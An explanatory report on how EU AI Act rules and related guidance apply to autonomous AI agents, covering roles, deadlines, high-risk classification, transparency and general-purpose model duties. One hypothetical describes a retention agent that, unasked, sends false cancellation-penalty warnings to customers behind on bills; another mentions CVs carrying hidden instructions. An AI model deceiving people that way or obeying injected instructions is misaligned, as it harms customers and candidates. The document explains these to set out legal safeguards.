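# How AI law and security guidance treat autonomous AI agents

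## What AI agents are and what kinds of rules apply to them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort job applications, write and test code, and process invoices. Most agents contain a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund.

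Few binding rules mention AI agents by name, but several bodies of rules apply to them. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024 that covers AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. General laws on matters such as data protection and product liability also apply. Standards bodies and government agencies have added technical standards and security advice, some of it still in draft. Which of these matter to a company depends on what its agent consists of, whether the company built the agent or only uses it, and what the agent does.

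### The parts of an agent and how they work together

An agent has five main parts. The language model generates plans and requests for action, but it cannot look anything up or change anything on its own. It does so through tools, such as a search function, a customer database, an email account or a payment service. Planning software runs the model repeatedly, passes its requests to the tools and feeds the results back. Memory stores what the model would otherwise lose between runs, from notes on the current task to records of earlier ones. Permissions set what the agent may do with each tool, for instance issue refunds only up to €100. Developers can enforce permissions in software outside the model, so that the limits hold whatever text the model generates.

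Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The planning software passes the message to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model generates a short plan (find the order, check the refund policy, pay) and requests the first step, a look-up in the order database. The software looks up the order, which is nine days old and cost €40, and adds this result to the model's input. The model then requests the refund policy and, because the order qualifies, requests a refund. The payment service returns an error because the customer's card has expired. After the error is added to its input, the model changes the plan and opens a ticket for a human employee. The run ends when the model generates a message to the customer without making another request.

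A chatbot that only answers questions would have explained the refund policy, correctly or not, and left a person to make the payment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five operational traits that set agents apart. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model.

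The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers for companies, describes the boundary between agents and other AI as blurry and still evolving. The Commission finds broad agreement that, at a minimum, an agent takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. Some agents require confirmation before every action, others run to the end unattended, and many fall in between. Some people use "agentic AI" only for larger systems that combine several agents.

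### Models and systems

The EU AI Act separates AI models from AI systems and attaches different duties to each. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The language models inside most agents are GPAI models. An AI system is the usable product or service built around one or more models. According to recital 97 of the Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

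An agent normally has such an interface and a GPAI model inside it, so the European Commission treats the typical agent as an AI system that contains at least one GPAI model. It keeps the word "typically" because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people apply the term to quite different things. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, lists "Agentic AI" in an annex as an example in a residual category of "emerging AI technologies". The category is part of a list of codes that assessment bodies use to state which types of system they are applying to examine. The entry does not define agents or give their builders any new duty.

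One agent can therefore involve two sets of duties. Nannini and colleagues explain that if a software company builds an agent on another firm's model, the model developer is responsible for the model and the software company is responsible for the agent as a system. The heaviest system-level duties apply only if the agent is a high-risk AI system. High-risk is the Act's strictest permitted tier, and it covers systems with a sensitive intended use, such as hiring, or a safety role in a regulated product.

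This division of duties requires a clearer boundary between model and system than currently exists. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which describe a model only by its place in a system. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model in general. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. An agent's tools, planning software and permissions would then all belong to the system. The proposal has no legal force, but it would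 help settle who is responsible when a company modifies an agent and it is unclear whether the change affects the model or only the software around it.

Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components the developers had added had elicited the output.

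### Providers and deployers

The AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A company that gives its agent away is still a provider. So is a retailer that commissions an agent from a contractor and offers it under its own brand. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

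For an agent that screens CVs, the firm that trains the language model is the provider of a GPAI model. The software company that connects the model to calendars and applicant records and sells the result under its own name is the provider of an AI system. An employer that uses the agent to shortlist candidates is the deployer. The candidates are neither providers nor deployers, though the agent's output may determine whether they get an interview. Someone who uses an agent at home to plan a holiday is also not a deployer.

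One organisation can hold more than one role. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer. A developer that sells agents built on its own model is the provider of both the model and the agents. These roles determine an organisation's duties under the Act, but they do not by themselves determine who pays when an agent causes harm, which depends on liability law and contracts.

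### Four kinds of instrument

Binding law comes from legislatures, and breaking it can lead to penalties. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act. According to the European Commission, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The maximum is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, while the AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises GPAI models and some systems. Other binding laws also apply. Nannini and colleagues map eight more EU instruments or groups of instruments onto agents, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive.

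A code of practice is a voluntary document that spells out how a company can meet duties that the law states in general terms. Independent experts wrote the GPAI Code of Practice of July 2025 in a process that the AI Office organised and nearly 1,000 stakeholders joined. The Commission and the AI Board, a group of member-state representatives, then confirmed that the code was adequate. A model provider that signs the code can show compliance by following it. A provider that declines to sign breaks no rule, but it has the same underlying duties and must show compliance by other adequate means. Signing brings a modest legal benefit, since the European Parliament and Council state in a recital to the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

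Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, do give that presumption. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers don't have to follow the standard, but those that don't must show compliance themselves. The European Commission calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". In May 2023 it asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on the high-risk requirements, and they missed the August 2025 deadline. Nannini and colleagues report that by January 2026 only the draft on quality management had completed public consultation, and that CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the set in the last quarter of 2026.

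Voluntary guidance is the loosest category. Regulators, security agencies and standards institutes issue it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. It includes the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system, which are not legally binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, has a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. Each overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of use. NIST plans five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

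The project's title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their non-statutory documents. The new term does not imply greater capability, because the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

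### When the EU rules apply

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus changed the later stages. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The legislators postponed those rules because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules. Enforcement of other parts of the Act began as planned on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

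| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the GPAI duties; transparency rules for AI systems that interact with people or generate content |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
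| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for systems with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The table leaves out one exception that could matter a good deal for agents. A high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start will come under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design does not change significantly. Providers can add a tool or replace the underlying model at any time, so much will depend on whether such changes count as significant.

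The later dates change little for an agent that never enters the high-risk tier, such as the one handling the broken kettle. The Act's bans and transparency rules apply to it now, and its provider and deployer must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI. Most other legal constraints on it come from general law.

### Four views of how to govern agents

The European Commission holds that existing law suffices because the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover agents. Critics, several of whom Nannini and colleagues cite, reply that the Act was written for fixed products with stable risks and settled roles, and that agents that adapt and delegate do not fit those assumptions well. Joint guidance from six security agencies focuses on restricting what agents can access and do. Officials in the United States and Singapore have mostly favoured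 developing standards and voluntary frameworks before binding rules for agents.

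## The view that existing EU law covers agents: duties for agents as AI systems

In its official answers for companies, the European Commission treats AI agents as AI systems under the AI Act, not as a separate category. On this view, legislators don't need to pass a new law for agents, and companies can work out their duties from the existing Act.

### The Commission's case

Legislators wrote the Act around what an AI system does and what people use it for, and left its internal design out of the definition. Nannini and colleagues describe this as deliberate, since a technology-neutral definition does not need updating whenever designs change. The unsettled meaning of "agent" is a good argument for that choice, because a legal category modelled on the agents of 2026 could easily miss those of 2028. Such a category would also give companies a reason to relabel or redesign products to avoid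 it.

The Act's list of high-risk uses can also change. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission reviews the list every year. When certain conditions are met, it can add a use through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that is quicker to pass than a new law. If agents prove dangerous in a new line of work, the Commission could therefore add that use to the list without defining an agent.

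Officials have defended this position fairly confidently. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that journalists asked the Commission in September 2026 about a call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development. A spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

The European Commission is more guarded in its official answers on agents. It calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage" because agents are recent and changing fast. The AI Office is monitoring agents and will consider new strategies "if need be". It has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

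In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents. The Commission has since discussed agents in two sets of guidelines, one on high-risk classification and one on transparency. Neither is binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk guidelines, dated 19 May 2026, are a draft, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission approved the text of the transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

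### Testing the definition against an agent

Article 3(1) defines an AI system through seven elements. The online shop's agent from the kettle example makes a convenient test.

The system must be machine-based, which all software is. It must also be designed to operate with some autonomy, as the shop's agent did when it looked up the order and requested a refund without anyone approving either step. Nannini and colleagues point out that the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" also covers agents that ask for confirmation before every action. The third element, adaptiveness after deployment, is optional because the definition uses the word "may". An agent that stores notes from earlier runs is usually adaptive anyway.

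The system must also work towards explicit or implicit objectives, in this case settling the customer's complaint. It must infer from its input how to generate outputs, as the model did when it turned a message about a broken kettle into a plan. The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the agent produced at least content and decisions. Finally, the outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A refund changes a bank balance, and the support ticket the agent opened when the card failed changed the shop's records.

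The Commission's claim that agents meet the definition therefore looks sound, but it establishes fairly little because the definition is very broad. The definition covers even an AI-based spam filter, though not a fixed script that refunds every order under €50, since the script infers nothing. An agent that meets the definition falls under the Act, but its duties depend mostly on what it is for and whom it deals with.

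### Prohibited manipulation and exploitation

The bans in Article 5 apply to every AI system, whatever its risk tier. The European Commission singles out two as "particularly relevant" to agents. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion of behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

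Both bans cover a system's effects as well as its objectives. This matters for agents because they can adopt a manipulative tactic that nobody asked for. Suppose a subscription company tells an agent to persuade customers not to cancel. The agent can see which customers are behind on their bills, and it reuses whatever messages have worked before. If it starts sending those customers false warnings about cancellation penalties, the company could be in breach even though no employee wrote or approved the warnings. The outcome would depend largely on whether the harm was significant.

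The Commission concludes that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design and development. In this example, the builder could withhold the billing records from the agent and test its messages for false claims before release.

The nine prohibited practices listed on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, also include emotion recognition in workplaces. A hiring agent that inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews could fall under that ban, and if it did, documentation and oversight would not make it lawful.

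### When an agent is high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to regulated products, and their safety components, that an outside body must assess before sale. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data, which would be classed as high-risk in this way if its intended purpose meets the legal definition of a medical device.

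The second route, which is likely to apply to more agents, is Annex III of the Act. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the specific uses listed count.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The agent's architecture is irrelevant, and the European Commission explains in the May draft that the presence of a human is too. A CV-ranking agent remains high-risk even if the provider requires a recruiter to approve each shortlist, because the agent still serves the same purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status.

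#### The filter and agents made of several parts

Article 6(3) offers a way out for some systems with an Annex III use, which the Commission calls the filter. A provider may classify its own system as not high-risk if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
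- prepares for an assessment that comes later

Software that converts CVs into a standard file format could qualify for the filter, but software that scores them could not. A system also cannot qualify if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them, for instance by predicting their job performance.

In its draft, the Commission assesses several components as one system where together they materially influence a decision about a person. It extends this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Suppose one component of a hiring agent reads CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third books interviews. Under the draft, the builder cannot apply the filter to the first and third separately by arguing that they do only clerical work. A function can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does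 not feed the decision.

The draft is slightly inconsistent on this point. A later paragraph makes the filter unavailable to any system that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a joint high-risk purpose. Read literally, this would remove the exemption for separable functions whenever they are part of an agent. The narrower reading, which keeps that condition, fits better with the rest of the draft, but builders will need the final version to settle the question.

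#### Agents sold for many purposes

The draft has larger consequences for the many companies that sell agents as tools for almost any office task. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will deem the system's intended purpose to include those uses, and the whole system then counts as high-risk. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. For example, a provider that advertises an agent as help "from finance to HR" would struggle to avoid the high-risk classification by pointing to a clause that forbids recruitment.

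The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk, and comments that it "may set a high bar". Nannini and colleagues see a dilemma for companies whose customers decide what the agent does. Such a company can either exclude hiring, credit and healthcare in both its contracts and its software, and lose customers in those fields, or build the agent to the most demanding standard it can foresee needing.

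A provider could contest the Commission's reading in court. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies and treats reasonably foreseeable misuse separately. Yet the draft gives weight to whether high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" when the provider has not excluded them. One reply is that a company that advertises an agent for every task has specified every task. This is convincing if the advertising mentions HR, but less so if the provider never mentioned a sensitive use.

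### What the builder of a high-risk agent must do

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. The table applies them to an agent that ranks job candidates.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Identify risks to candidates' rights, including from steps the agent takes without approval |
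| 10 | Data governance | Check data for gaps and bias, such as past hiring that favoured men |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the model, tools and permissions in enough detail for an authority to assess them |
| 12 | Logging | Record events automatically, such as tool calls and changes to a ranking |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Give employers instructions that cover the agent's accuracy and known limits |
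| 14 | Human oversight | Enable a recruiter to understand, override and stop the agent |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test the rankings, and defend against CVs that contain hidden instructions |

The requirements are general, and the harmonised standards meant to supply the detail were unfinished when Nannini and colleagues studied them. According to their paper, the draft cybersecurity standard gives the example of an email agent that is allowed to read messages but not to send or delete them. The draft also lists agents that can run any code they generate as a risk. For Article 9, Nannini and colleagues expect builders to record which actions need a human and which the agent carries out alone. Critics of the Act dispute whether a human can in practice oversee an agent that takes many quick steps.

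Checking for bias can require sensitive data, because a builder that does not know candidates' ethnicity cannot easily tell whether the agent ranks one group lower. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. For hiring, Article 43 lets the provider do this itself, while outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database under Article 49. After release, it must monitor how the agent performs and report serious incidents to the authorities.

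### What the user of a high-risk agent must do

An employer that rents a hiring agent over the internet is still its deployer, even if it has no access to the agent's code and little say in its updates. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "authority" over a system as responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used, which does not require technical control. Individual recruiters who work under the employer's instructions are not separate deployers.

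Article 26 sets the deployer's duties. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the agent and, if it has reason to think the agent poses a risk, suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.

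The employer must keep the agent's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold only some of the logs, so a careful employer would arrange access to the rest by contract. Six months may be too short for a rejected candidate who only later suspects discrimination, although other laws can require longer storage.

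People affected by the agent have a right to know about it. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Under Article 26(11), deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A candidate should therefore learn that an agent helped rank the applications, even if the candidate deals only with a human recruiter.

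Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result and what they will do if it occurs. A city council that uses an agent to rank job applicants must carry out the assessment, while an ordinary private employer using the same agent need not, even though candidates face much the same risks. The private employer may still owe a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and under the AI Act it is expected to use the provider's information for that assessment.

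### What agents must disclose

The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 and cover far more agents than the high-risk rules do. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deep fakes, the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and certain published texts on matters of public interest.

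According to the European Commission, a company outside the EU must comply with the rules if it puts an agent on the EU market or if people in the EU use the agent's output, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. Agents released under a free and open-source licence are not exempt. A developer that publishes only a component, such as a library that connects models to tools, has no duty under Article 50.

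#### Agents that deal with third parties

Unlike a chatbot, which talks to the person who opened it, an agent may also contact people who never chose to use AI. The July guidelines apply Article 50(1) to agents that can interact with the person instructing them or with anyone else while carrying out a task, for example by managing correspondence, negotiating contracts or making purchases. The Commission wants such agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table for a customer would have to tell the employee who answers that it is artificial and whom it is calling for.

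When builders cannot know in advance whom an agent will contact, which is often the case, the Commission expects them to build disclosure into the architecture so that the agent identifies itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. Background exchanges between agents are exempt if their output is not meant to reach a person, but an agent is not exempt if it works through a second agent that then talks to a person.

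The agent must also identify itself to its own user at the start of every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result. A user who approves a purchase would then know that the recommendation came from software, not a colleague. The guidelines mention cases where the agent relies on output from other AI systems.

The second disclosure, naming the person behind the agent, goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission bases this disclosure on the need for transparency about who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. The aim is sensible, since a seller who agrees a price with an agent needs to know who will pay. But the guidelines are not binding, and a provider fined only for leaving out the name would have a reasonable argument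 against the fine in court.

#### What counts as disclosure

Providers can choose how to make the disclosure. The Commission's examples include an AI label at the top of an email and a spoken statement at the start of a call. A notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. Riskier settings are likely to need reminders. According to the Commission, these include complaints handling, financial advice, and situations where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. The Commission also suggests that agents could prove their identity and authority with electronic credentials held in EU digital identity wallets.

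Providers may skip the notice if it is obvious that the user is interacting with an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt". The exception covers a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot open to the public. A company also cannot avoid disclosure just by allowing an employee to step in. Human involvement removes the need for the notice only if humans properly review and send the messages themselves.

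### A hiring agent and a refund agent compared

Two agents might be built on the same language model with similar planning software. The first reads CVs, scores each candidate against a job description, gives the recruiter a list of the best five, and then chats with those five to check their availability. The second, the shop's agent, answers complaints and issues refunds of up to €100.

The hiring agent is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems for analysing and filtering applications and for evaluating candidates. The May draft contains an almost identical example, a tool that produces rankings such as "top 5 candidates", which recruiters can override. The European Commission classifies it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision and could place candidates of a certain gender, or with disabilities, lower. The filter in Article 6(3) does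 not exempt the agent, because scoring candidates evaluates them personally and is therefore profiling. The builder must comply with Articles 9 to 15 and, because the agent also chats with candidates, with Article 50. The employer must comply with Article 26.

Annex III does not list handling refunds, so the shop's agent is not high-risk as long as its purpose does not change. Its builder must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, and may have to mark the text the agent generates. The shop itself has few duties under the Act.

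| Who | Main duties under the AI Act | Apply from | Maximum fine (fixed sum or share of worldwide turnover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of the hiring agent | Articles 9 to 15, quality management, conformity assessment, registration, monitoring, incident reports | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Builder of the hiring agent | Disclosure to candidates who chat with the agent; marking of generated content where required | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
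| Employer | Follow instructions, oversee and monitor the agent, keep logs for six months, inform workers and candidates | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Public-sector employer, in addition | Fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 December 2027 | Left to national law |
| Builder of the refund agent | Disclosure to customers; marking of generated content where required | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
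| Shop | Support for staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 | Left to national law |
| All of them | No prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 for most bans | €35 million or 7% |

For systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, the marking duty applies from 2 December 2026.

The refund agent's position in the table could change if the shop used it differently. Nannini and colleagues note that a customer service agent becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. Suppose the shop starts to offer payment by instalments and the agent assesses which customers can afford them. Evaluating a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III use, so the agent would move into the strictest tier even if its model and most of its tools stayed the same. If the shop made that change itself, it could also take on the provider's duties.

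The tiers reflect what is at stake for the people affected, and an agent's power to act does not by itself raise its tier. The agent that pays out money therefore has lighter duties than the one that only draws up a list. The mapping by Nannini and colleagues includes coding agents that can commit code, run tests and deploy software to a test environment, but the only AI Act duties it lists for them are those on transparency. This limits the Commission's case, because an agent with wide access to a company's systems can do serious damage without being put to a use listed in Annex III. The best answer is that other EU laws already govern payments, personal data and software security.

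### Other EU laws that an agent's actions trigger

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories, from customer service to healthcare, and list the laws that each category's typical actions trigger. They find that which laws apply depends much less on the agent's technology than on what it does, the field it works in, and whose rights it affects.

The GDPR applies to nearly all agents because most of them handle names, emails or other personal data. Article 22, which is especially relevant to hiring, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An agent that rejected candidates without human review could breach it. If a recruiter genuinely reconsiders each rejection, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but the agent remains high-risk under the AI Act.

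The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. It can apply when a coding agent writes code that goes into such a product. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, becomes relevant when an agent publishes on a platform, as marketing agents often do. The EU's payment services rules may apply when agents make payments, and its network security directive, NIS2, may apply when they manage computer systems for essential services. Consumer law applies alongside all of these. The European Commission points out that a trader may have to tell consumers before a sale that a service runs on AI, even where the AI Act would treat this as obvious.

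Giving an agent a new tool can make another law relevant. If the shop's agent has handled only private messages and now starts answering customer reviews on an online marketplace, the Digital Services Act may become relevant. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise builders to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They consider this more fundamental than classifying the agent's architecture.

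## Duties for the general-purpose models inside agents

Under the AI Act, the provider of the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model inside an agent has the same duties whether customers use the model to process refunds or to rank job applicants. A lightly regulated agent can therefore run on one of the most heavily regulated models in Europe.

### Why regulate the model

Many companies build agents, but far fewer can train the models behind them. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the strictest model rules as relevant only to a "small number of providers". If one of these providers' models can carry out a cyberattack, any agent built on it may be able to as well. The provider can test for that ability once, before release. Without model-level rules, each agent builder would have to run the same test, usually with less expertise and no access to the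 model's parameters.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the model is the most effective place for developers to deal with some agent risks, such as reproducing sensitive training data and generating prohibited content. Agent builders can filter the output but usually cannot retrain the model. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet says that model providers bear a particular responsibility because they have the most resources and technical expertise.

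The rules for general-purpose models also partly fill the gap in the high-risk tier's coverage of coding agents. If a coding agent runs on one of the most advanced models, that model's provider must have assessed the risk of large-scale cyberattacks.

### What every model provider must do

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test for whether a model counts as general-purpose AI (GPAI). Its training must have used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and it must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Meeting the computing threshold is not enough by itself. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not a GPAI model, however much computing power its training used. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement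 on them.

Article 53 gives providers of GPAI models four main duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains in plain terms:

- write technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model a separate set of information about its intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and training data, and about the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it
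- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

For agents, the information that model providers give builders matters most. The company that makes the hiring agent must tell employers about the agent's accuracy and known limits, which is hard to do without knowing the model's limits. Model providers must supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date. A builder that doesn't receive it can complain to the AI Office, but companies along the chain may still lack information they need.

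Providers of free and open-source models need not prepare either set of documentation, unless the model is a GPAI model with systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. A model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Providers of qualifying models must publish the models' parameters and information on their architecture, capabilities and limitations, so an agent builder should still have something to work from.

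### When a model carries systemic risk

The Act's heavier duties apply to GPAI models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, such a risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on them. The impact may come from the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights.

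Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

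The count is cumulative. The European Commission includes fine-tuning and the computing power used to generate private synthetic training data, even data that the developer then discards, but leaves out safety testing and failed experiments. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it, which can be before training starts. They can argue that a particular model is not among the most advanced or poses no systemic risk for other reasons, but not that their safeguards make it harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

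The Commission acknowledges that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. It is useful because companies can estimate it before a model exists. It fits agents less well, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) without having to count the compute that trained the larger model. Letting an agent work longer on each task can also improve its results without any further training.

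Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and access to tools. In its official answer on agents, the Commission writes that these factors "can be decisive". A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could therefore come under the heavier rules if it could work unattended for days across many tools as well as the leading models do. Tool access alone would not be enough, since nearly any language model can be connected to a search engine.

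### The additional duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

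The Act leaves the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose Safety and Security chapter sets out ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. Before releasing a model, it identifies the systemic risks, works out how each could lead to harm, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must leave a safety margin for mistakes in the tests and for later gains in capability. If the risks are unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or withhold it from release. It sends the AI Office the results in a Model Report, normally by the day of release.

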